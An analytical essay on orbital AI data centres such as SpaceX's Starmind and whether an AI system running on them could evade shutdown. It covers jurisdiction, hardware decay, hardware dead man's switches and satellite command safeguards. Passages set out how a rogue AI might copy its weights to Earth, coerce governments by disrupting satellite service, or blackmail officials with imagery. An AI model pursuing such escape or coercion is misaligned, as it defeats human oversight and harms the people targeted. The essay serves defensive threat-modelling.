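On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised SpaceX to operate up to one million Starmind satellites at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km. Each satellite is 70 to 75 metres in size, according to Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026). Nine companies have announced plans for orbital data centres, but so far the FCC has approved only SpaceX's, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

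The order, DA 26-1273, requires SpaceX to have one satellite in orbit by 25 November 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. If SpaceX had exactly 500,000 in orbit at the 2038 deadline, it would have to launch an average of 250,000 a year to meet the 2040 one. It launched about 2,500 Starlink satellites in 2025.

Ordinary traffic will travel by laser between satellites. In its February notice accepting the application, the FCC said these links may pass through Starlink. SpaceX may use radio to command the satellites only as a backup and in emergencies, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* and Radar Digital's *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million AI satellites* (2026). Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) describes a broader permission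 to supplement the laser links with radio.

Laser beams are narrow, which makes them hard to jam from the ground. But if Starmind's normal route to Earth runs through Starlink, whoever controls Starlink can cut that connection. The backup radio link would give SpaceX a second way to send a shutdown command, if the satellites still accepted SpaceX's keys.

The FCC did not assess whether the data centres would make money or stay cool enough to work. SpaceX has warned investors that the technology is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report relayed by Via Satellite (2026).

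### The launch price at which orbit becomes competitive

The main attraction of orbit is sunlight. In an orbit that follows the line between day and night, a solar panel produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground, and the data centre hardly needs batteries. Launching everything is the main cost. Forethought compared the cost of building and running one gigawatt of computing for five years, including $25.6 billion of chips in every case.

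| Location | Launch price per kg | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | – | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, own solar panels with gas backup | – | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit | $250 | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit | $100 | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit | $50 | $30.3 billion |

Computing in orbit becomes competitive at launch prices of around $100 per kg, compared with about $1,500 today. Forethought expects SpaceX's Starship to reach that price if both parts of the rocket can fly about ten times. Each flight would then cost roughly $14 million and carry 150 tonnes, or $93 per kg. By early 2026 SpaceX had reused the lower part but not the upper part, which has to survive re-entry from orbit.

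*Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, gives a much less favourable estimate. It puts the five-year cost of a gigawatt, excluding chips, at $135.6 billion in orbit and $16.6 billion on the ground. Forethought's figures at $100 per kg, also excluding chips, are $9.4 billion in orbit and about $12 billion on the ground, so the two estimates differ mostly on the cost of orbit.

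One reason is that NSDPI's figure assumes a launch price of $1,600 per kg. It also assumes that the satellites are in sunlight only 60 percent of the time, which is too low for the orbits companies have in mind. But even at $1 per kg, its total would be $58.9 billion, because it uses the cost and weight of current Starlink satellites. Companies would therefore need much cheaper and lighter satellites as well as cheaper launches.

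Forethought thinks orbital data centres are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, though they could house much of the new capacity built in the following decade. In its slow scenario, companies put about 4 gigawatts into orbit in 2031, when data centres on the ground might already have added 100 gigawatts. Its fast scenario has up to 100 gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2030. That would need more than 10,000 launches in a year, but US regulators currently allow only 145 Starship launches a year. An AI probably could not move most of its computing into orbit this decade.

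### The case that orbit is out of reach

Leicht (2026), who writes about AI policy, accepts that American law would still apply to an American company's satellites but thinks it would be harder to enforce. If an AI on the ground went wrong, the government could send in the National Guard or have the electricity company switch off the substation. If the AI were in orbit, the government would have to shoot down an American company's satellites or hope that the company obeyed a court.

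*Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), a JURIST commentary by Vishal Sharma, argues that orbital AI systems "cannot be easily shut down, sanctioned, or inspected." On this view, an operator in orbit could trade with everyone on Earth, and nobody could remove it without military force.

| Method | Data centre on the ground | Data centre in orbit |
|---|---|---|
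| Cut the power | Often possible within minutes | Impossible from the ground, since each satellite has solar panels |
| Enter and disconnect the machines | Police can do it | Nobody can |
| Order the operator to shut down | Works if the operator obeys and still has control | The same |
| Cut its communications | A few cables | Antennas in several countries |
| Stop supplies | Chips, spare parts, technicians | Rockets |
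| Destroy it | May kill people nearby | Kills no one, but leaves debris |

The castle comparison is misleading in one respect, because a satellite's owner, unlike a castle's, cannot reinforce it or repair it after an attack once it is in orbit. Armour is also heavy, and a satellite cannot be concealed.

### The operator is still on Earth

A company that owns an orbital data centre has staff, offices and bank accounts on the ground. A court could fine the company, freeze its money or jail its executives until someone sent the shutdown command. This threat would probably be enough for a company that wants to stay in business, and it would work the same way if the data centre were on a ship in the middle of the ocean.

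Pressure on the operator would not be enough to switch off the computing if the operator had lost control to the AI. Leicht also expects pressure on staff to become less useful as AI agents take over research and development.

Leicht proposes requiring a remote off switch before anyone launches enough computing to be dangerous. It could be a dead man's switch, which turns the computers off unless they keep receiving a signal from Earth. A government could then stop the AI by closing the ground stations. The switch would have to be part of the hardware, because an AI that controlled the satellites' software could delete a software switch.

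A dead man's switch would have its own dangers. Anyone who blocked the signal for long enough could shut down computing that hospitals or armies relied on. Whoever held the switch would also have a great deal of power over the AI industry, so Leicht wants governments to decide who controls it before an emergency.

### Whose law applies in orbit

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. It also requires the appropriate state to authorise and continually supervise what a company does there. Under Article VIII, the state that has a satellite on its register keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Starmind satellites on the American register would therefore be under American jurisdiction, much as a ship is under the law of the country whose flag it flies.

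Sharma's point about other countries is more convincing. If a European customer's data leaked from an American satellite, European privacy law would still apply, but no European court could seize the computer, and the treaty doesn't oblige the United States to enforce European privacy law. This is a real gap, but it already exists for computers on the ground. A European court can't seize a computer in Texas either, though in both cases it can fine the company's European business or block its service.

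Places that would otherwise have hosted data centres would lose more influence if the computing moved to orbit. A county can now refuse planning permission, and a country that hosts data centres can bargain over access to them. Leicht expects much of that influence to pass to the federal agencies that license launches and radio frequencies, and to the few towns with launch sites, such as Starbase, Texas, whose mayor is a SpaceX executive.

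An operator might also look for a more lenient government. Shipping companies often register vessels in countries with few rules and little ability to enforce them, and some change flags when a regulator causes them trouble. Critics of orbital computing fear that satellite operators would do the same. Inspection would be even harder in space, because observers with a good telescope can see a satellite but not what it is computing.

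Changing flags is harder for satellites, though. Under the Registration Convention, only a state that took part in a launch can register the satellite. That state also remains liable for damage the satellite causes, even if the owner sells it abroad. An operator that wanted a lenient flag would therefore probably have to arrange it before launch, perhaps by setting up a company in a country that would agree to count as a launching state.

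It would then need a rocket. American companies can't export rocket technology without permission, so the US government could obstruct an attempt by SpaceX to move its launches abroad. Leicht lists Norway, Sweden, Scotland, New Zealand, Canada and Australia as democracies with coasts suitable for launching into these orbits, and thinks companies might shop among them for better terms. None of them has a reputation for ignoring its treaty obligations. Flags of convenience would become a bigger worry if a country with weak regulation could offer cheap launches.

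### Five years without resupply

Technicians replace failed chips every day in data centres on the ground, but nobody can do this in orbit. Forethought therefore assumes that an orbital data centre loses 9 percent of its remaining computing capacity each year, which would leave about 62 percent after five years.

The 9 percent figure comes from Meta's 16,384-chip cluster on the ground, which had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. If each failure had permanently disabled a chip, the annual loss would have been about 17 percent. Forethought's lower figure presumably leaves out faults that did not destroy a chip. Nobody knows the rate for large numbers of chips in orbit, so the table shows both.

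| Years without resupply | Computing left at 9% a year | Computing left at 17% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 83% |
| 3 | 75% | 57% |
| 5 | 62% | 39% |
| 10 | 39% | 16% |

Either rate is too slow to help a government in an emergency. An AI that kept 62 percent of a large data centre would still have a lot of computing power. It could also survive a much greater loss, because a copy of the model might fit on a single satellite, though it would then run more slowly or in fewer copies.

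The AI's position relative to its opponents would worsen much faster. Forethought expects new chips to become 5 to 10 times as energy-efficient every few years. If data centres on Earth replaced their chips once in five years with ones five times as efficient, the orbiting computers' capacity relative to those data centres would fall to about an eighth of its original level. This would make it harder for the AI to defend itself against hackers and other AI systems.

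Other parts would wear out too. Forethought's design includes about 50 percent more solar panels than the satellite needs at first, to allow for their decay, so the power supply would probably outlast many of the chips. The thrusters are more of a problem, because Starlink's are rated for only five years. Without thrusters, a satellite can't dodge debris, and drag from the thin air at 500 km eventually brings it down.

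A higher orbit would solve the drag problem but expose the chips to more radiation. Google tested one of its AI chips and found the first memory faults at a dose that a shielded satellite at 550 km would take about 13 years to receive. At 800 to 1,000 km, the satellite would receive that dose in one or two years. Heavier shielding would help somewhat, but the operator would have to fit it before launch. An AI that seized satellites built for a low orbit could not count on them lasting if it moved them higher.

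If Starmind's satellites last five years each, SpaceX will have to launch 200,000 replacements a year to keep a million working. At 50 to a rocket, that is 4,000 launches a year, or about 11 a day. A government could therefore shrink the constellation by closing the launch sites, but the full effect would take years.

Resupply also explains why Leicht and Forethought disagree about whether orbital data centres are easy to destroy. Leicht thinks space favours the attacker because nobody can put a satellite in a bunker. Forethought thinks large constellations favour the defender because the owner can launch replacements in batches. As with Starlink, Forethought is probably right only if the owner has working launch sites.

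### No bystanders

Bombing a data centre on Earth could kill its staff and people nearby, and an AI might exploit this by running in a building beside a hospital. Nobody lives near an orbital data centre, so a government might be more willing to attack one if the attack didn't endanger crewed spacecraft.

The government would still have to consider the debris, especially since Starmind at its full size would exceed the runaway threshold in Lewis's model. The government would also face the same shortage of interceptors as it would against Starlink. A gentler option would be to send a spacecraft to turn a satellite's solar panels away from the Sun, but visiting a million satellites individually would not be feasible.

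NSDPI compares constellations with another design, a single huge station with solar panels several kilometres long. One hit on a vital part could disable it. The choice of design also affects what an AI could do in orbit. Training a leading model requires thousands of chips to exchange results at every step. Most current laser links between satellites are far too slow for this, so Forethought expects constellations to run existing models rather than train new ones.

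NSDPI disagrees and considers training a promising early use, because it can tolerate delays in communication with the ground. That doesn't answer Forethought's objection, which is about the links between chips. A single station would avoid the problem by connecting its chips with cables. It would be the best design for an AI to train a more capable successor in orbit, but also the easiest to destroy. Google hopes to do without a single station by flying satellites very close together, where laser links can be much faster, but nobody has yet shown that this works at the necessary scale.

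### Surviving in orbit and having influence on Earth

An AI cut off from the ground could keep computing for years, but it could not threaten a government, pay anyone or order more satellites. The successful demonstrations in orbit so far have also depended on links to the ground. The Qwen3 test began with a question sent from Earth. In another demonstration, described in China in Space's *AI Constellation Successfully Tasks Robots on Earth From Orbit*, robots on the ground needed a link to receive tasks from an AI on Chinese satellites.

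Leicht doubts that ground stations would give governments lasting leverage, because an operator with a backup site could soon restore the connection. This is true if the operator is cooperating with the AI or if only one country closes its stations. But an AI with no help on Earth could not build a new antenna, so it would have to find an existing one that still worked and was connected to something useful.

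If Starmind's traffic passes through Starlink, an AI that also controlled Starlink could in principle reach the dish of any of its millions of customers. A government can make this difficult within its borders by jamming the signal. Forethought reports that Iran's jamming in 2026 at one point blocked more than 80 percent of Starlink's data. SpaceX reduced the loss to around 10 percent in some places but never fully restored the service. An AI would have to counter jamming without SpaceX's engineers, and governments could also ask customers to unplug their dishes.

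However, the AI might use even a short connection to send a copy of itself back to Earth. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At one gigabit a second, a helper on the ground could receive it in a little over two hours. Forethought suggests designing orbital data centres so that the model never has to leave the satellites, mainly to protect it from theft. If the hardware prevented the model from leaving, this kind of escape would also be harder.

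Without such a limit, a government would have to keep the links closed for as long as the satellites worked. It would also have to watch for people willing to help the AI, though the police could reach them and their antennas.

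## Whether disruption from orbit would make anyone comply

An AI that controlled satellites could harm people by cutting off a service, but it would gain from this only if someone gave it what it wanted in order to end the harm. Schelling's account of compellence implies four conditions:

- The victim understands what the AI is demanding.
- The AI can start the harm and can also stop it.
- The victim believes the harm will come, or continue, if it refuses.
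- The victim believes the harm will end if it complies.

### How often threats between states have worked

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened military force if it refused. The target complied in full in 87 of them.

| Threats | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41% |
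| With a show of force, such as mobilising troops | 162 | 50% |
| Without a show of force | 48 | 12.5% |
| Threatening state spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Threatening state spent less | 47 | 60% |
| Threatening state had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 33 | 18% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |

Verbal threats alone seldom worked, which supports Schelling's view that the coercer usually has to start acting to be believed. More surprisingly, stronger states did worse. Sechser suggests that a powerful state's demands raise the stakes for the target's reputation, which gives the target more reason to resist. Giving in may also invite another demand.

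These are simple correlations, and states choose when to make threats. A weak state may threaten only when it expects to win, which would make weakness look more useful than it is. The data also exclude threats made during wars and threats involving anyone other than states, so they contain no case that closely resembles an AI with satellites.

Still, an AI would probably succeed less than 41 percent of the time. A state whose demand is refused can sometimes take what it wanted by force, as the American-led coalition did in 1991 when it drove Iraq out of Kuwait. An AI with only satellites has no army, and its target would know that.

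### Staying hidden or making a demand

To coerce anyone, an AI has to reveal that someone is causing the harm and wants something. If an AI had secretly caused Starlink's worldwide outage in July 2025, nobody would have conceded anything. Customers would have waited for SpaceX to fix the fault, as they did.

An AI that claimed responsibility for an outage afterwards would prove little, because anyone could make the same claim. Announcing the outage in advance would be better proof, for example by telling a government that service over a certain city will stop at noon for ten minutes. But this would also alert the operator to an intruder and show roughly where to look, so a more convincing demonstration would probably make the AI lose its access sooner.

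An AI inside 10 or 15 operators could reduce this problem by sacrificing one fleet for the demonstration and keeping the others in reserve. But the demonstration would prompt every other operator to look for the same intruder, and the AI couldn't show that it controlled the other fleets without exposing its access to them too.

A victim can also mistake a disruption for a threat. The Space Review warns that routing software might cut off one group of users in a crisis. The government on the side that lost service could then retaliate, even though nobody had made a demand.

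Stopping the harm is easy at first, since an operator can restore a signal as quickly as it can cut one, but it gets harder once the victim responds. If a government closes the ground stations to lock the AI out, the AI may be unable to restore service even if the government later agrees to its terms. A customer who has already switched to another provider gains little from regaining the old service.

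The AI's biggest problem is making its promise to stop believable. A government that complied would have no good way to check that the AI had left the system, and an AI that stayed could make another demand. The AI could build some trust by making small demands and keeping its word each time. It could also return the satellites' keys as part of a deal, but it would then have nothing left to threaten with. The lawful owner of a constellation can make a more believable promise, because it can sign a contract and has a business to lose if it breaks its word.

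Coercion is easier when the demand is easy to meet. A government might quietly agree to delay an investigation or leave a computer running, but it is much less likely to change a law publicly under such pressure from an AI system.

### The 2022 shutoff over Kherson

No AI is known to have tried any of this, but people who control Starlink have several times affected a war by restricting the service. The fullest account of the earliest case is a Reuters investigation, published in The Asian Age as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025).

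In late September 2022 Ukraine was trying to retake the Kherson region from Russia. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk instructed a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage there and in some other occupied areas. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official said the outage caused an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav to fail. Ukraine later recaptured Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

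SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it. Reuters could not establish why or exactly when Musk gave the order, or how long the outage lasted. The three sources thought he feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke a Russian nuclear attack.

If the account is right, the shutoff was brute force in Schelling's sense, because nobody told Ukraine what it had to do to get the service back. Soldiers at the front could not tell whether the outage was a fault or sabotage. The shutoff may have stopped one operation, but it didn't change the Ukrainian government's aims.

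People often confuse this episode with another from the same month. Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had switched off coverage near Crimea to prevent an attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that there had been no coverage to switch off and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to provide it. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. A refusal can still matter as much as a shutoff, and people outside the company may never hear about it.

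### The minerals talks of 2025

In February 2025 the United States wanted a large share of the revenue from Ukraine's minerals. After Zelensky rejected an early proposal, American negotiators raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink, according to three Reuters sources cited in Global News' *U.S. threatened to cut Ukraine’s Starlink access over minerals* (2025). One source said Ukraine was told it faced an imminent shutoff if it did not reach a deal.

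Musk called the report false but offered no evidence, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk denies US threat to cut Starlink over Ukraine minerals deal*. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio also denied in March that anyone had made such a threat. In the same exchange, which CTV News reported, Musk told Poland's foreign minister that "there is no substitute for Starlink."

Starlink stayed on, and the two countries signed a minerals agreement on 30 April. The agreement left out the American demand that Ukraine repay past aid. If the threat was real, it may have helped bring about a deal, but on better terms for Ukraine than those first proposed. Nobody can separate the threat's effect from that of other pressure, since the United States also paused military aid and intelligence sharing in March. Ukraine had its own reasons to want American investment, too.

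The reports also led people to look for alternatives to Starlink. By early March the French satellite company Eutelsat was discussing with the EU how it could supply Ukraine, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025). Eutelsat had about 600 satellites in low orbit, compared with Starlink's 7,000 at the time, so it could not have replaced Starlink quickly. But each threat of this kind gives the victim another reason to pay for a backup, so repeating the threat makes it less effective.

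### Speed limits, first for Russia and then for Ukraine

Russian forces were using Starlink too. In late 2025 a Russian drone unit began attacking moving vehicles on the highway that supplies Ukrainian troops in the western Donbas, guiding its drones by video. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that in early 2026 terminals in the area stopped working above a certain speed, which made the terminals much less useful on a drone. Ukrainian terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield, Starlink's version for governments.

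Nobody offered to restore the Russian terminals in return for a concession. The aim was to take away a weapon, which did not require Russia's agreement. The number of attacks the cutoff prevented is unknown. Control of satellites seems to work better for denying an opponent something than for bargaining, since denial doesn't depend on what the opponent decides.

In October 2026, Ukraine's own forces faced a speed limit, and this time the United States demanded that Ukraine stop its attacks on Russian oil refineries, which President Trump blamed for high fuel prices before the midterm elections. Banco and Slattery reported that his envoys complained at a meeting in Miami on 9 October that Ukraine had ignored repeated requests. Two days later Trump announced an "energy ceasefire" that neither side had confirmed. American officials threatened to withhold warnings of Russian missile launches,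 and The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine to resume refinery strikes after U.S. cuts intelligence sharing, Starlink* (2026) reports that no warnings came on the nights of 12 and 13 October.

On 14 October, Ukrainian drones with Starshield terminals began losing their connections above 160 km/h. According to Meduza, the limit fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day and then rose again. The restrictions disrupted attacks on Russian supply lines and slowed the interceptors that Ukraine uses against Russian drones.

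Officials disagree about who was responsible. A senior US official told Reuters the president had never made such a request. Administration sources told Axios the administration had nothing to do with the restrictions, according to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026). Musk first said the US government decided any limits on Starshield. He later said Ukraine's military had broken the civilian service's terms by using it for attacks, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Ukraine Military Violated Starlink Terms of Service* (2026).

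Accounts of Ukraine's response also conflict. Zelensky said Ukraine had paused its refinery strikes for three days under the supposed ceasefire while Russia kept attacking. He announced on 15 October, the day after the restrictions began, that the pause was over. On this account, the restrictions achieved the opposite of what the United States wanted. But YAC News' *Ukraine resumes strikes on Russian refineries after pause due to sustained pressure* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report of a two-week pause ending on 30 October. Both accounts may be partly right, since Zelensky said his forces had acted "a little more cautiously" for a few days without any order to hold back, according to Hodunova's *Ukraine paused attacks on oil refineries for 3 days* (2026).

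Talks in Oslo on 20 October eased the dispute. The missile warnings had already resumed by then, according to *Zelensky hails resumption of US advance warning of strikes on Ukraine* (The Straits Times, 2026). The Ukrainian news digest *Зеленський* (h.ua, 2026) reports that terminals were working at 420 km/h by the morning of 24 October. On 9 November a drone hit Kirishi, Russia's second-largest refinery, according to *Russia and Ukraine keep ignoring Donald Trump* (Cook, 2026).

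So if this was coercion, it produced at most two weeks of restraint. Ukraine depended on the service in battle, and the people restricting it could restore it at any time and did not risk being locked out. An AI that had broken into Starlink would not have any of these advantages for long.

This failure is only limited evidence that disruption from orbit doesn't make states comply. The restrictions were partial and deniable, and Meduza thinks Washington was not trying to cripple Ukraine's military. A complete cut-off might have achieved more. The United States was also asking for a lot, because the refinery strikes were among Ukraine's best ways of hurting Russia. Ukraine might have agreed to a smaller demand.

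### Years of jamming

Interference with satellite navigation has disrupted some countries for much longer than any Starlink restriction has. North Korea has repeatedly jammed GPS in South Korea since 2010, and interference around the Baltic has been common since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. No affected country is known to have made a concession in response.

Victims have mostly adapted. In April 2024 Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia because the airport's landing procedures relied on GPS, which was being disrupted. The airport introduced procedures that used ground beacons, and flights resumed after about a month. Estonia did not change its policy towards Russia.

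This is only moderate evidence that an AI would fail, because most jamming comes with no demand. Armed forces jam signals mainly to protect themselves from drones and missiles, so a government could not end the interference by complying. But the Tartu case does show that when people expect a nuisance to last, they will install a beacon if that is easier than changing foreign policy.

### An illustration of shrinking harm

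A simple calculation shows why backups matter so much to a coercer. It starts from the well-known estimate of what losing GPS would cost the United States, and the other numbers are invented.

Suppose that an outage costs $1 billion a day at first and that backups steadily halve the daily cost every week. After t days the cost is 2^(−t/7) billion dollars a day. The total cost could therefore never exceed 7 ÷ ln 2 billion dollars, or about $10.1 billion, however long the AI kept the service off.

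A government deciding whether to comply should count only the harm still to come, because complying won't undo the harm it has already suffered. The remaining harm halves every week, from $10.1 billion at the start to $5 billion after one week and $0.6 billion after four, so the AI's bargaining power halves every week too.

The government also has to discount this for the chance that the AI will break its promise. If C is the cost of the concession, H the harm still to come and p the probability that the AI will stop if the government complies, complying makes sense only if C is less than p × H. After one week, a government that thought the AI was as likely as not to keep its word should pay no more than $2.5 billion. It should pay less if it expected to regain control of the satellites soon or thought that paying would invite more demands.

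The result depends heavily on the backups.

| What happens to the daily cost of $1 billion | Harm in the first 30 days | Harm still to come after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every week | $9.6 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Halves every four weeks | $21 billion | $19 billion |
| Falls quickly, but never below $0.2 billion | $14 billion | $0.2 billion a day, without limit |
| Stays the same for 30 days, then halves every week | $30 billion | $10 billion |
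| Never falls, because backups fail | $30 billion | $1 billion a day, without limit |

In the third and last rows, the victim no longer benefits from waiting. Even $0.2 billion a day adds up to $73 billion a year, so an AI that could prevent a full recovery would have more leverage than one that caused a worse but shorter crisis.

The fourth row may be closest to what would happen if the United States lost GPS. O'Connor and colleagues estimated that losses in mobile phone networks would rise through the first month as the clocks at the masts drifted. A government could then be under more pressure in the third week than in the first, and would look safer than it was if judged by the first row.

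Losses would start much lower if an AI held only commercial satellites. If they began at the roughly $33 million a day that Starlink's customers pay for the service and halved every week, they would total about $330 million worldwide. That figure leaves out the service's value to an army, so Ukraine is a better test than the economic estimates.

### A state with no other link

Now suppose the victim is an island state whose only working connection to the world is a satellite service, and that losing it costs the country a fifth of its daily economic output (also an invented figure).

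Five weeks without the service, about as long as Tonga waited for its cable in 2022, would cost the island seven days' output, and a full year would cost 73. In the American case, if losses halve every week, the total never exceeds about an eighth of what the United States now produces in a day. The island's losses would be tiny by American standards, but its government would be under far more pressure than the American one, and that pressure wouldn't fade.

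Such a state might also be useful to an AI, since it could license a ground station, agree to register satellites or let a company open a bank account. A friendly ground station would be particularly valuable because the AI's main weakness is that it could lose access to antennas.

Even here the AI's position would be weak. Another satellite company could fly in terminals within days, unless the AI also controlled that company's network. Neighbouring countries could send ships and planes, and could press the island to refuse the AI's demands. Coercion would be most likely to succeed against a government that was isolated politically as well as physically.

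### Blackmail from satellite pictures

Blackmail seems to let the AI make a demand while staying hidden. It can threaten one official in private, and the official has good reason to keep quiet. The AI also doesn't need to reveal that it controls any satellites. But it would have difficulty getting material damaging enough that the official would comply to keep it secret.

The best commercial satellite images have a resolution of 30 cm a pixel. At that resolution a car is about 15 pixels long and 6 wide, which is enough to tell a van from a saloon but not to read the number plate. A person seen from above covers one or two pixels. Companies are working towards 10 cm a pixel, at which a person would be about five pixels by three, too few to show a face.

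Timing is just as limiting. If 500 imaging satellites let the AI view most places every six hours, and an official visits a house for an hour in daylight, the chance that a satellite passes over during the visit is about one in six. Cloud lowers the chance of a clear picture to about one in 15, so the AI would probably miss a single secret meeting.

Repeated visits are easier to catch than a single one. An official who made the same visit every week for a year would appear in three or four clear pictures on average, if the passes were spread evenly through the day. The AI would still have to know whose car it was. Most of the 500 satellites would take coarser pictures than the best ones, so the AI would rarely get both the sharpest images and frequent coverage of the same place. Radar satellites could fill some of the gaps at night or under cloud, but they are even worse at identifying a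 particular car.

Large, immobile or expensive things make better blackmail material. A mansion that an official could not afford, a military base that a government denies having or a tanker that is breaking sanctions will still be there on the satellite's next pass. But journalists and rival governments can buy similar pictures, and the AI can't blackmail anyone over something that others are likely to discover.

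Blackmail also has trouble meeting the conditions for compellence. Once the AI publishes a picture, it can't undo that and has no further leverage over the official. If it doesn't publish, it keeps its copy, so the official has to worry about another demand. A picture can also expose the AI, because investigators can use the shadows and viewing angle to work out when it was taken and which satellites were overhead.

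Satellite pictures would therefore be most useful for corroborating other evidence, such as messages or bank records the AI had stolen. A picture of a car outside a house proves little on its own, but it could show that a stolen message about a meeting there was genuine. However, an AI that could steal the messages would already have most of what it needed for blackmail.

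## Safeguards on satellite command authority

An AI cannot use a satellite that rejects its commands. An operator can block a harmful command at several points between the control room and the thrusters. The operator can also prepare to limit the damage or regain control of the satellite if a harmful command gets through. The table lists these safeguards in the order a command would reach them.

| Safeguard | Failure it stops | What it misses | How widely operators use it |
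|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by more than one person | A mistake, or one dishonest employee | A group that agrees to misuse the fleet; software that acts without asking | Routine on science and military missions, but not for each manoeuvre of a large constellation |
| Custody of keys | Theft of the codes that authorise commands | Misuse by someone with permission to use them | Strict in the armed forces; little public evidence about companies |
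| Encryption and authentication | Commands from outsiders | Commands from inside the control centre | Common, but weak or missing on some satellites |
| Signed software updates | Altered software from an outsider | Harmful software with a genuine signature | Incomplete |
| Onboard limits | Extreme commands, whoever sends them | Harm within the limits; changes to the limits | Common for protecting equipment; little evidence of use against a hostile operator |
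| Safe behaviour without contact | Damage after the ground goes silent | An intruder who stays in contact | Most satellites have a safe mode; fewer can dodge alone |
| Independent recovery path | A lasting lockout of the owner | Misuse by whoever controls the path | Apparently rare |

There seems to be no public count of how many satellites have each safeguard, and general accounts of the industry conflict. SpaceNews reported in 2020 that operators had widely adopted many of the basic measures, which include encrypting and authenticating the command link. The Space Review lists weak or missing encryption of commands, single-factor authentication and unsigned software among the weaknesses that researchers have described for over a decade. Both accounts could be right if the few companies that own most satellites protect them well and many smaller operators do not.

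### From approval to a valid command

Satellites can't normally check how many people approved a command, but designers could change that with cryptography. They could give each of three officers a key and program the satellite to carry out a dangerous command only if at least two of the officers have signed it with their keys.

Suppose that a command needs signatures from two of three officers, and that an intruder has a 5 percent chance of compromising each officer in a year, independently of the others. The chance of compromising at least two is 3p²(1 − p) + p³ with p = 0.05, or about 0.7 percent. Having only two officers and requiring both to sign would lower it to 0.25 percent. But if each officer were independently unreachable 5 percent of the time, the operator would be unable to send an emergency command almost 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent under the two-of-three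 rule.

Requiring two officers to approve a command would add less protection than if their errors were independent, because officers who read the same screen can approve the same bad command. If an AI agent wrote both the command file and its summary, the officers would in effect be trusting the agent. At least one of them needs a separate tool that works out from the file itself what the satellite would do.

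Operators can keep their keys in a tamper-resistant device that signs commands but never reveals the key. An intruder can't carry the key away, so once locked out of the device, they can no longer sign commands. However, a person or an AI with permission to use the device can get commands signed without seeing the key. The device could record each signature and limit the number per hour, which would slow an attempt to command a whole fleet. The Space Review warns that the place where an operator stores its keys is rarely as well protected as the spacecraft.

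Authentication matters more than encryption for keeping control of a satellite. It proves that a command came from someone with the right key and that nobody has altered it, whereas encryption hides what the command contains. In a typical system, the control centre and the satellite share a secret key. The control centre feeds the key, a counter and the command into a mathematical function to produce a short tag, which it sends with the command. The satellite repeats the calculation and accepts the command only if the tags match and the counter is higher than the last one it accepted. A random guess at a 128-bit tag has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of succeeding. The counter check makes the satellite reject a genuine command that someone has recorded and sent again.

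The White House's *Cybersecurity Principles for Space Systems* (Space Policy Directive 5, 2020) sets the goal of "positive control", which it defines as assurance that a spacecraft will execute only commands from an authorised source, in the proper order and at the intended time. If a satellite operator put an AI in charge of its control centre, the AI's commands could meet every part of that definition even while it was misusing the satellites.

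Software updates usually need a different method, the digital signature. The operator signs the file with a private key, and the satellite checks it with a public key that can't be used to sign anything. But satellite builders buy many of their parts, and those parts have their own software. CYSAT, which organises conferences on space cybersecurity, reported that one company's reaction wheel checked its firmware without using a signature. A check such as a simple checksum detects accidental damage, but anyone who alters the file can calculate a new checksum. CYSAT also reported that a flaw in a single model of satellite radio put 28 missions at risk.

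The Space Review article proposes making signed updates mandatory, but this would not have stopped the attack in its scenario, in which 200 satellites stop obeying their owners. The operators' own update system had signed the harmful software. Operators would also have to separate the people and computers that write software from those that sign it.

### The authority to dodge

Onboard limits are the only safeguard that still works when a harmful command is valid. They matter most for the thrusters, where they also involve the hardest trade-off in constellation design. A satellite that can dodge without permission stays safe when it has no contact with ground controllers, but its software then has the authority to act before people can veto the action. Kaczmarek warns that a compromised autonomous system could carry out damaging actions before controllers could intervene.

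One safeguard would be to have people review every manoeuvre. Starlink now makes about 1,100 a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about a dozen people working eight-hour shifts, which SpaceX could easily afford. But the reviewers would see the same predictions as the software and have little basis for disagreeing with it, so they would probably approve everything. They would also delay urgent manoeuvres. And if Starmind reached a million satellites that manoeuvred as often as Starlink's do, it would need more than 1,100 reviewers a day.

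The realistic alternative is to set limits in advance, and the designers then have to choose what to limit.

Limiting the size of manoeuvres is a workable safeguard because a satellite needs very little thrust to avoid a collision. A small burn along the direction of travel changes the satellite's orbital period, so with each orbit it drifts further from where it would otherwise have been. After a time t, a speed change of Δv has moved it by roughly 3 × Δv × t.

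| Warning time | Change in speed needed to move 1 km |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.4 cm a second |
| 12 hours | 0.8 cm a second |
| 5 hours | 2 cm a second |
| 95 minutes (one orbit) | 6 cm a second |

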